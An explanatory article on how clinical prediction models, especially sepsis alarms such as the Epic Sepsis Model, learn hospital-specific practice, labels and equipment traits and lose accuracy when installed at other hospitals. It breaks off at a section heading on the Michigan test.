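# Moving safety practices learned from clinicians to hospitals with different protocols

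## What does it mean for a model to learn safe practice from clinicians?

Many hospitals now run machine-learning models on their electronic records. Some models raise an alarm when a patient seems to be getting worse, and others suggest a treatment. Developers train them on the records of past patients, often from one hospital or a handful, and then install them elsewhere. But hospital records largely log what staff did, such as which tests they ordered, which drugs they gave, and when they moved someone to intensive care. A model trained on these records learns how those clinicians worked as well as facts about disease, and what it learns about their practice may not hold in a hospital that works differently.

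Much of what hospital staff do is precaution. For example, doctors treating sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection) start antibiotics before the laboratory has confirmed any infection. Nurses repeat a blood test for lactate, which builds up when tissues are short of oxygen, to see whether treatment is working. If blood pressure stays low, doctors give a vasopressor, a drug that raises it, but limit the dose. Too much norepinephrine, the usual first choice, can disturb the heart's rhythm or cut off blood to tissues, according to the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026). When a patient on an ordinary ward deteriorates, staff can call a rapid response team, a small group with intensive-care skills that comes to the bedside.

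International guidelines cover most of this, though loosely. The Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), in its *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), advises antibiotics ideally within an hour for septic shock or probable sepsis, and within three hours when sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock. It suggests repeating lactate tests to guide treatment, without fixing an interval, and adding vasopressin, a second vasopressor, when norepinephrine doses are climbing, without specifying a threshold dose. Each hospital has to fill these gaps. One intensive care unit, described in *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock* (2026), adds vasopressin when more than 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute fails to maintain blood pressure. Other units use different thresholds, and hospitals differ widely in how they use vasopressin. SCCM's panel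 rated the evidence behind many of its recommendations as low or very low, so two hospitals can disagree without either being careless.

A rule like that unit's is a protocol, a hospital's agreed way of handling a situation. Local practice is what the clinicians there actually do, whether or not a protocol requires it, and it is what the records contain.

A model learns safe practice from a database that records what clinicians did without their reasons. Two patients might each have a second lactate test at three in the morning, one because the protocol calls for a repeat and the other because a nurse thought the patient looked grey. The database records both tests the same way. If a doctor considers a higher dose and decides against it, the database usually has no record of that decision. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, calls it a core problem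 for treatment models that the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons the record captures incompletely. Zhao adds that a recorded "action" may be an order that nobody carried out.

### Sepsis and its definition

Most research on borrowed hospital models concerns sepsis, partly because of its toll, which Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, put at about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Early treatment can save lives, so an early alarm is attractive. Zhao adds that sepsis draws researchers who study treatment because its care is a series of decisions, its outcomes are grave, and large collections of records exist.

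Sepsis is also a hard case because no test can establish who has it. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) acknowledged this in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* and offered criteria that researchers could apply to records instead. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if staff suspect an infection and the patient's organ function worsens by at least two points on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). The data behind the definition came from 1.3 million encounters at 12 hospitals around Pittsburgh. In those data, "suspected infection" meant that staff had sent a body fluid for culture (an attempt to grow bacteria from it) and given antibiotics.

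SOFA grades six systems from 0 to 4: breathing, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. A two-point rise is associated with a hospital death rate above 10%. Some grades come from measurements, such as creatinine for the kidneys, but the circulation grade also depends on treatment. A patient with low blood pressure and no drugs scores 1. After an hour on norepinephrine, even at a low dose, the same patient scores 3, so starting the drug is enough to produce the two-point rise. Above 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the score is 4.

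*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) updated the score for the first time in 30 years, using 3.34 million intensive-care encounters in nine countries. SOFA-2 has new cut-offs and counts newer organ-support treatments. It predicts death slightly better than the old score, but *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (2026) notes that nobody yet understands well how individual patients shift between grades when a hospital switches. A model that learned from labels based on the old score may therefore be judged against a different score, even in its original hospital.

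### Three ways practice enters a model

A model can use clinicians' decisions as predictive signals. If doctors order lactate mainly for patients who worry them, the order predicts sepsis before the result comes back. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million admissions. The data included no vital signs or test results, only demographics, details known at admission, and the charges generated by clinicians' first-day decisions. The models predicted death in hospital with an area under the curve of 0.89 (a measure explained below, on which 1 is perfect), close to published models that used the full record. Full-record models could therefore score almost as well by relying on clinicians' decisions, though the study does not prove that they do. Such a model can be accurate and still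 give staff little information beyond what they already suspected, and its accuracy depends on clinicians at the next hospital ordering tests for similar reasons.

Practice can also be part of the label, the thing the model has to predict. Sepsis-3 labels depend on clinicians' decisions to order cultures and give antibiotics. *Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb* (Edinburgh, Eglen and colleagues, 2022) applied the definition to data from a Dutch hospital. That hospital preventively gives the antibiotic cefotaxime, 16 doses over four days, to everyone it expects to stay in intensive care for at least a day or two. Code that treated every new antibiotic as a sign of suspected infection would mark many of these patients as infected. Edinburgh and colleagues had to exclude cefotaxime for the first four days, which they knew to do because they knew the protocol. SCCM suggests this type of preventive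 treatment only for ventilated patients in units where resistant bacteria are rare, so many hospitals will not follow this practice.

Researchers build the sepsis label in different ways. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, with the first dose given no more than 72 hours before the culture order or 24 hours after it. Shah, MacCallum and colleagues (2021), in *Descriptors of Sepsis Using the Sepsis-3 Criteria*, used British intensive-care records and accepted a new or stronger antibiotic with no culture. They also scored an organ as healthy when its data were missing, so a unit that tests less will tend to record less sepsis. The choice of label can greatly change how many patients count as septic. Edinburgh and colleagues' Sepsis-3 code marked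 32% of 20,091 first admissions in Amsterdam as septic around admission, while an older set of criteria, based on the admission form, the diagnosis and early antibiotics, marked 15%.

In treatment models, "practice" means the treatments clinicians give. The simplest models suggest what clinicians gave to similar patients. More ambitious ones search the records for choices that led to better outcomes, but their designers usually keep them close to what clinicians did because records contain little evidence about treatments that nobody tried. In the unit that adds vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.1 micrograms, few patients will have stayed on higher doses of norepinephrine alone. A model trained there has almost nothing from which to learn how such patients would do, and it will still lack that evidence when it is moved to another hospital.

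### Measuring an alarm

An alarm model gives each patient a score, and staff see an alarm when the score passes the alarm threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alarm goes off, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it does not. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The usual summary across all thresholds is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. A model that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

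None of these measures takes account of how common sepsis is, and nurses feel that directly. What matters to them is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct:

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Wong and colleagues found that Epic's sepsis model had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83% at the University of Michigan, where they had set the threshold to catch 60% of cases. If 4% of 10,000 patients have sepsis, a model with these values flags 240 of the 400 with sepsis and 1,632 of the 9,600 without it, so about 13% of its alarms are correct. At a hospital where 2% have sepsis, the same model would flag 120 of the 200 with sepsis and 1,666 of the 9,800 without it, so about 7% of its alarms would be correct. Staff there would answer about 15 alarms for each case of sepsis the model catches, compared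 with about eight at the first hospital, even though the model is unchanged and its AUROC could be identical in both places.

A change in prevalence from 4% to 2% is plausible. Sepsis rates ranged from 2.2% to 7.1% across the four American health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Specificity also changes in practice, and sometimes improves. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, which had the lowest sepsis rate of the four, specificity was 96% and 20% of alarms were correct. The arithmetic isolates the effect of prevalence and does not predict the results at a given hospital.

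A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk of sepsis turn out to have it. In a new hospital, a model can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, for example by overestimating every patient's risk. This matters if staff act on the number.

### The records researchers use

Few hospitals release their data, so the same intensive-care databases recur throughout this field.

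| Database | Where the records come from | Size | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, from 2008 | 73,181 intensive-care stays up to 2019 | Interim culture results; deaths more than a year after last discharge; barcode records of drugs given, before the 2014–2016 rollout |
| eICU | 208 US hospitals in a remote-monitoring program run by Philips, 2014–2015 | 200,859 stays | Culture results at 89% of hospitals; drug infusions at 27%; free-text notes |
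| AmsterdamUMCdb | Intensive and medium care units of one Dutch university hospital, 2003–2016 | 23,106 admissions | Organ scores from before admission, for many patients; consistent records of sepsis at admission |

Missing data limits which questions a database can answer. In *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) explain that clinicians entered culture results by hand, and that the table is empty for most hospitals. For those hospitals, the table can't be used for a Sepsis-3 label that needs a culture result. Vasopressor doses are in the infusion table, which more than a quarter of the hospitals left blank. Pollard and colleagues also warn that eICU's medication table lists drugs that were ordered but not necessarily given. In *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) could separate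 orders from doses given, because nurses at the Boston hospital had begun scanning barcodes at the bedside. A later version of MIMIC-IV runs to 2022, according to *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026).

External validation means testing a model on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. Training on MIMIC and testing on eICU qualifies, since the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC is not in the Philips program that supplied eICU. Training on MIMIC-III, the previous version, and testing on MIMIC-IV doesn't qualify, because both come from the same hospital and their collection periods overlap from 2008 to 2012.

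### Patients, workflow and equipment

The difficulty of moving a model between hospitals is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (2024) lists changes in technology, policy, behaviour and demographics among its causes. Between hospitals, these amount to differences in patients, workflow and equipment.

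Patients at different hospitals differ in how often they have sepsis and in what else is wrong with them, and the patients at a single hospital can also change in these ways over time. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022) describes an American hospital that received many feverish patients without bacterial sepsis during COVID-19. Daily alerts from its sepsis model rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital stopped using the model.

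Workflow covers protocols, staffing and documentation, such as who orders a lactate test, how soon, and whether anyone records it. Differences in workflow are harder to spot because the same data can mean different things. For example, a lactate order creates the same entry whether it came from a worried doctor or an automatic admission bundle.

A hospital's equipment determines which measurements are available and how good they are. SOFA's breathing grade uses oxygen measured in arterial blood. A hospital that draws arterial samples less often may rely on a fingertip sensor, which SCCM describes as less accurate for patients in shock and those with darker skin. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* (2026) notes that SOFA-2 allows substitute measures when the main one is unavailable. Two hospitals can therefore reach the same grade using different instruments.

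A test in one outside hospital covers only one combination of protocol, staffing level, data system and calendar year. Zhao argues that external validation should cover a range of each, and that a treatment policy that passed in one hospital may fail under another's documentation or staffing. A hospital about to switch a model on can check it more directly through local validation, a test on its own patients.

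## How do a hospital's habits and equipment get into a model's predictions?

Two hospitals that admit the same kinds of patients can still need different predictions from the same data. Local practice affects a model through treatment, which changes who dies, and through orders and labels. Much of some models' apparent accuracy comes from scores produced after staff have begun to worry about a patient. The measuring equipment also affects the data.

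### Orders as signals

*Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) points out that intensive care units record age and vital signs for almost everyone but measure lactate when clinicians suspect sepsis or failing circulation. How strongly a lactate order suggests sepsis depends on which patients get the test. Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients, including 50 with sepsis. Clinicians at A order lactate on suspicion, while B measures it routinely at admission for nearly half of its patients.

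| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients with a lactate order | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Other patients with a lactate order | 60 of 950 | 405 of 950 |
| Risk of sepsis given an order | 40% | 10% |
| Risk of sepsis given no order | 1.1% | 0.9% |

A model trained at A whose only input was whether someone had ordered lactate would give each of B's 450 tested patients a 40% risk. Its predictions would add up to about 186 cases of sepsis at B, where there are 50. With an alarm threshold of 20%, it would raise 100 alarms at A, 40 of them correct, and 450 at B, 45 of them correct. A model trained at B would give tested patients a 10% risk, so at the same threshold it would raise no alarms at A and miss all 50 septic patients. Recalibrating the scores would correct the percentages, but the lactate order would still be less useful at B than at A. Used alone, it has an AUROC of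 0.87 at A and 0.74 at B.

Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from. Write X for the patient's recorded physiology and H for the hospital:

odds(sepsis | X, order, H) = odds(sepsis | X, H) × [P(order | sepsis, X, H) ÷ P(order | no sepsis, X, H)]

The first factor on the right concerns the patient and may be the same at both hospitals. The ratio in brackets concerns how clinicians order tests. In the example, which leaves X out, the first factor is 50 to 950 at both hospitals. Clinicians at A test 80% of septic patients and 6.3% of the others, a ratio of 12.7. Clinicians at B test 90% and 42.6%, a ratio of 2.1. The risk given physiology and orders therefore depends on how a hospital's clinicians order tests, even when sepsis behaves the same way at both hospitals.

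A test order is informative because clinicians notice things that nobody writes down, such as a patient looking grey. If clinicians ordered tests using only what is in the record, the ratio would be 1 once the model had X, and the order would add no information.

The effect is large in real records. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) tried to predict three-year survival for all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared how well the result and the timing of the order (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival. After adjustment for age, sex and race, simply having the test ordered was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the tests. Either the result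 or the timing improved prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of those.

In their white blood cell example, 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so even normal results at that hour come from patients someone was worried about. Being an inpatient explained only part of the pattern. For 22 tests, an order was instead associated with better survival. Cholesterol tests followed this pattern because these hospitals typically ordered them at routine check-ups.

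Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models crude, using one test at a time plus demographics, so their figures do not measure how much timing would add to a model that has the whole record. Lactate was one of the tests whose result predicted better than its timing, though the two together did best. The researchers also pooled data from their two hospitals and warned that a survival model built on such patterns might be useful only at those hospitals.

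Hospitals routinely collect blood in the early morning so that doctors have results for their rounds three to four hours later, according to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. Where every patient is tested this way, the fact that a sample was taken at 4 a.m. reveals little about the patient. The review also describes researchers who saw a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients and attributed it to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of that rhythm to more frequent testing of sicker patients. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia and found that those in a high-severity class had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest.

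### Good treatment hides risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted and the rest treated as outpatients. One of the methods learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. This pattern was real in the records because clinicians usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

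The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, scoring 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. They had almost certainly also learned the asthma pattern. The team knew how to fix that error, but nobody could find out what else the networks had learned, so the team chose logistic regression.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They used a model that displays the effect of each input as a graph. It scored 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, and its graphs showed the asthma effect, which a doctor could delete or redraw. The graphs also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The dataset stored unmeasured blood urea nitrogen as zero, and the model predicted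 lower risk for those patients, probably because doctors skip the test in patients who look well.

A later account of this work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list and observes that such patterns are not necessarily right or wrong. The low predicted risk for patients with asthma is correct as a forecast of deaths under the usual care, but it becomes dangerous when someone uses it to choose a patient's care.

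Usual care differs between hospitals, so a model's predictions can also be wrong when it is moved from one hospital to another. Caruana and colleagues tested on patients from the same dataset, so their study establishes the mechanism but does not measure the error after a move. As an invented example, suppose 5% of asthmatic pneumonia patients die in intensive care and 20% die on an ordinary ward. A hospital that sends 90% of them to intensive care will have a death rate of 6.5%, while one that sends 30% will have a rate of 15.5%. A model trained at the first hospital would predict a 6.5% risk for these patients at the second, less than half the true rate.

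If a hospital gives antibiotics early and they work, some patients never reach the two-point rise in organ scores used to define sepsis, so the records used to train sepsis models count them as not having had it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect of care on outcomes as a causal problem that correct timestamps cannot solve. It asks developers to state that a prediction holds under the care in the records, and to support any claim about a treatment's effect with a causal or comparative study.

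### Labels built from clinicians' decisions

Because a Sepsis-3 label usually requires a culture as well as antibiotics, a hospital that takes more cultures will tend to record more sepsis even if its patients are no sicker. This affects both a model's training and its measured performance. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have an infection and worsening organ function. The same model flags 200 patients at each hospital, including 80 of those 100. One hospital takes cultures from 90% of the infected patients and the other from 60%, whether or not the model flagged them. The first will count 72 of the 200 alarms as correct and the second 48, so the model's positive predictive value is 36% at the first and 24% at the second, although it performed equally well at both. A model trained on the second hospital's records would also be trained on data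 that label 40 of the 100 sick patients as free of sepsis.

Antibiotic habits can push the count up instead, as Amsterdam's preventive cefotaxime would have done if researchers had not excluded it.

Labels based on billing codes don't depend on cultures, but they do depend on how each hospital bills. The records-software company Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis to build its first sepsis model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, who took part in an evaluation of the model there, objected that "people bill differently across services and hospitals". Agniel and colleagues note that payment policies can influence a code more than the reason for the visit does. Billing codes also don't record when sepsis began, and Epic set onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics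 or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians at the training hospitals would recognise sepsis, and it could not learn from cases they missed.

*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians who know that a survey is about sepsis may suspect it sooner than they would on a busy ward. Even so, a gap that large means a model's alarm can come before the patient meets the definition but after the point when clinicians would have started antibiotics.

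The mixture of labels also makes published results hard to compare. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, reviewed 34 studies and sorted their sepsis definitions into Sepsis-3, the older Sepsis-2, billing codes, hospitals' own criteria and unclear ones. The pooled AUROC was 0.913, but they estimated that a comparable model in a new setting could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.660 to 0.983. The studies also differed in wards, patients and prediction times, so definitions are only one reason for that range. One of the review's affiliations is a company, AITRICS.

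### Scores that arrive after the suspicion

If clinicians usually act before a patient formally meets the sepsis criteria, a model can perform well by following the clinicians' actions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on Epic's first model with 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model produced a score every 20 minutes. The researchers took each patient's highest score before a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier.

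| Scores that counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test suggested treatment. At least one of these orders came before the sepsis criteria were met in 85% of the septic hospitalisations, and lactate was most often the first. The model did no better than guessing when evaluated only on scores from before any of these orders. Blood cultures mattered most. The AUROC was 0.53 with scores from before the culture order, compared with 0.61 with scores from before the fluid order. Doctors tend to order a culture when their suspicion is already strong.

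An earlier cut-off also gives a model less data. Septic patients had a median of 22 clinical orders on file at the first treatment order and 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. So lack of data seems to explain much of the Epic model's decline, and reliance on orders probably explains some of the rest.

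Yang and colleagues note that moving the cut-off also changes which patients the evaluation includes and how common sepsis is among them, so the size of the drop does not measure how much the model relied on clinicians' judgment. The first order is also an imperfect sign that a clinician suspects sepsis. It can come after hours of undocumented worry, or from a routine that involves no worry. At Michigan, 38% of the lactate orders for septic patients came from order sets, which are bundles of orders that clinicians can select with one click. At a hospital like B in the lactate example, "before the first lactate order" would often mean "before the admission routine", so the same evaluation would measure something else.

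Not every sepsis model has this weakness. Epic has since replaced the model with a second version, which Wong and colleagues checked in a similar way at four health systems. When they moved the cut-off from Sepsis-3 onset to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 (from 0.82 to 0.80 at Michigan). Each site had tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on, so these figures do not show how early an untuned copy would predict sepsis.

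### Traces of equipment

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from Indiana University's network for external validation. The three sets contained 158,323 images. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

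A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images. Much of the higher score came from recognising the hospital. A rule that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, scored 0.861. A network trained to identify the source of an image was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame to mark left or right helped reveal the source, but most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify it.

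To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was split between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's. When nearly all the pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, so that the hospital strongly predicted the diagnosis, the score rose to 0.899 on images from the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, and Mount Sinai's labelling method counted pneumonia more liberally than the others did.

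Scanners also left traces in the images within a single hospital. A network could perfectly distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays. The inpatient wards used portable Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Since pneumonia was more common on the wards, a model could use the make of scanner as a clue to the diagnosis, but that clue would be useless in a hospital that bought its machines differently.

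Bedside sensors also make errors that depend on the patient. The fingertip oxygen sensor, or pulse oximeter, shines light through the skin, and skin pigment affects the reading. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples. At the University of Michigan, when the oximeter read a reassuring 92% to 96%, the arterial sample showed a saturation below 88% in about 12% of Black patients and 4% of White patients.

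Pulse oximeter errors can affect both a sepsis model's inputs and its labels. Where staff seldom draw arterial blood, a patient with dark skin may appear better oxygenated than they are, get too low a respiratory score, and miss the two-point rise in SOFA score that Sepsis-3 requires. A model trained on those records could learn that such patients are at lower risk. A hospital that tests arterial blood more often would label the same patients differently, and the size of the error would vary with the hospital's sensors and patients.

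A hospital's equipment also includes its recording system. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using MIMIC and eICU. The Boston hospital behind MIMIC changed its bedside recording system during the collection period, and models that Pike trained on data from the old system kept their main advantages on data from the new one. Moving to eICU was harder because, although both databases recorded ventilation and level of consciousness in some form, the records did not mean the same thing. Pike could not find a definition of a ventilation episode that fitted both databases, or a safe way to match their consciousness scores, and had to leave ventilation and consciousness out of the models.

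### Which relations survive a move

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who work on causation, developed a formal method for determining which findings carry over from one site to another, a property they call transportability. The method starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The modeller then creates a selection diagram by adding a node labelled S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two sites. If a variable has no S arrow, the modeller assumes it arises in the same way at both sites.

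For the lactate example the diagram has these arrows:

- sepsis → recorded physiology → lactate order
- sepsis → unrecorded signs → lactate order
- S → lactate order

A model's predictions carry over unchanged between hospitals if patients with the same inputs have the same risk at each hospital. Suppose the model uses only recorded physiology. A patient with given physiology has the same risk of sepsis at A as at B, where clinicians test freely, so the relation between physiology and sepsis carries over. Now suppose the inputs also include whether someone ordered lactate. At A, a clinician probably ordered it because something looked worrying, while at B the order may be routine. The risk for the same inputs then depends on the hospital, and the relation no longer carries over.

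In a causal diagram, the order is a collider, which means it is a common effect of the hospital's habits and the patient's condition. Two otherwise unrelated causes become related once we know their common effect. If nurses had recorded the grey look, the model could use it directly, and the order would no longer matter.

Deleting the yes-or-no entry for the lactate test order does not solve the problem if the model still uses the test result. Only patients who had the test have a result, so a model that uses the result, or the fact that it is missing, is also using information about whether the test was ordered.

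The diagrams also indicate what a new hospital would have to measure for itself. In the asthma example, S points at the choice between intensive care and the ward, which in turn affects death. If the death rate under each kind of care is the same at both hospitals, the new hospital can borrow those rates and supply its own pattern of care:

P*(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, care) × P*(care | asthma)

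The star marks the new hospital, and the sum runs over the kinds of care. If the borrowed death rates are 5% and 20%, and 30% of patients go to intensive care, the formula gives the 15.5% from the earlier example. The formula fails if staff at the two hospitals choose whom to send to intensive care based on severity that nobody recorded, because the borrowed death rates would then describe different patients. In the lactate example, Hospital B could similarly keep the 5% prevalence and use its own testing rates for septic and other patients, which would lower the estimate from 40% to the correct 10%. To learn those rates, it would need records of patients whose sepsis status it already knows.

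The other routes have their own S arrows. When S points at culture orders, the relation between physiology and true sepsis may carry over to another hospital even though the relation between physiology and recorded sepsis does not. When S points at a measuring device, recorded physiology is no longer a safe input, because a saturation of 94% can mean different things on different sensors. When hospitals differ in how common sepsis is for reasons the model's inputs don't capture, S points at sepsis itself, and even the model that uses only physiology needs correcting.

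Selection diagrams help researchers reason about assumptions, but researchers have to supply those assumptions by deciding where the S arrows go. They cannot detect a missing arrow from the first hospital's records. An accurate diagram of two real hospitals, with different staff, software and patients, might have so many S arrows that very little learned at the first would apply at the second without new data.

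### Is a clinician's suspicion worth keeping?

An experienced nurse's worry is real information about the patient, often better than anything the monitors record, and a model that discards it will be less accurate at the hospital where it was trained. This is a good reason not to treat all these habits as contamination. Agniel and colleagues similarly thought that researchers could learn about patients' health by modelling these habits explicitly. In the lactate example, the order narrows hospital A's search from 1,000 patients to 100, who include 40 of the 50 septic ones. Without the order or any other information, every patient would have the same estimated risk of 5%.

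Real models do have other things to go on, so what matters is how much the orders add to them. Pike measured this with sets of inputs that grew step by step. The first set was mostly the latest value of each measurement. The second added the trend, severity and variability of the values over 48 hours. The third added when and how often staff had taken the measurements. Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients at the Boston hospital and tested them on later patients there and on 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals. The AUROCs for death in hospital were:

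| Inputs | Later patients, same hospital | 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurement | 0.876 | 0.818 |

The objection holds where the model was trained, but leaving out the timing and frequency of measurement makes predictions only about 0.005 worse there. The benefit of including them disappears at other hospitals. On Pike's main measure, log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, these inputs made no clear difference across all the outside patients and did slight but statistically clear harm when each hospital counted equally. Trends in the patients' own values improved predictions both where the model was trained and elsewhere.

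When Pike reversed the direction, models trained on the many hospitals in eICU did gain from the timing and frequency of measurement, and they kept the gain both in eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston. This was still true when Pike cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients, the size of the Boston one. Adding more Boston patients to the original training set produced no clear benefit in eICU. A wide range of measuring habits in the training data therefore seems to matter more than the number of patients. A model trained on many hospitals may learn what frequent testing means almost everywhere and give less weight to one unit's routine. Pike planned the reversed comparison only after seeing the earlier results, so it needs repeating.

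Even where inputs for the timing and frequency of measurements help, they make a model more fragile. Pike found that deleting the last 12 hours of measurements from the outside records raised log loss more than deleting the same number at random. The difference was 0.007 for models with trends alone and 0.032 for models that also used timing and frequency. Thinning out the measurements removed the advantage of the timing inputs, and retraining on equally thin records restored it. A hospital that measures less often than the training hospital might get worse predictions from a model with these inputs until someone retrains it.

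*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) takes the objection further and proposes that developers model the observation pattern alongside the patient's outcome. The method improved transfer in the setting studied, but the theory behind it covers only small changes in clinical practice. The paper also suggests a test that doesn't need a second hospital. Staffing and routines change at weekends, so a developer can check whether a model that works on weekdays still works at weekends.

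Pike's models predicted death, and only for patients who spent at least 48 hours in intensive care. A sepsis alarm on an ordinary ward has fewer measurements to draw on and may rely more on clinicians' orders. When an alarm is based on orders that reflect a clinician's suspicion, its value also depends on who receives it. A rapid response team that covers a whole hospital may find it useful to know that a ward nurse is worried, but the nurse who asked for a lactate test gains little from an alarm based on that request.

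## What happened when one sepsis alarm was installed in hundreds of hospitals?

Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The company already supplied records software to much of the American market (56% of hospitals and health systems by 2021, according to the University of Michigan). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call the model perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Independent teams have now tested it at enough hospitals to show how much its performance varies between them, and how much of that variation comes from the way people measure performance.

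Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. A penalty during training keeps the weights small, which reduces the effect of chance patterns in the training records. The weights are the same in every hospital. The inputs include antibiotics, which Wong and colleagues list among the likely reasons for the model's poor performance. Clinicians order antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis, so the score can rise because of a suspicion that the alarm was supposed to prompt.

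### The Michigan test

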